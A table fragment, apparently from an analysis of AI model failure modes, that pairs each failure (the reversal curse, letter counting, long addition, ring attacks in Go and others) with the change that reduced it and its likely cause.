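| White's illusion in small networks | Training scenes without one layer of surfaces in front of another | Diet |
| Missing an animal's extra leg | A small model that marks each object before counting (reduced) | Open: training and way of answering both differed |
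| Failing to edit the letters of real words | Byte-level models, or strings that reach the model in short pieces | Interface |
| Adding long numbers wrongly | Commas that line up the digit groups | Interface |
| Miscounting letters in long strings | Separate letters together with written steps (reduced) | Interface and architecture |
| The reversal curse | Training text in both orders, or practice at filling in blanks, as in diffusion models (reduced) | Diet or objective |
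| Using irrelevant details in math problems | Training on problems with distractors (reduced) | Diet |
| Failing at rare ciphers | A model trained for written reasoning (reduced) | Open: several things changed at once |
| Losing to ring attacks in Go | None so far, including a transformer version of KataGo | Evidence against convolution as the only cause |
| Failing at the ARC-AGI-3 games | Software that preserves the model's earlier reasoning | Interface |
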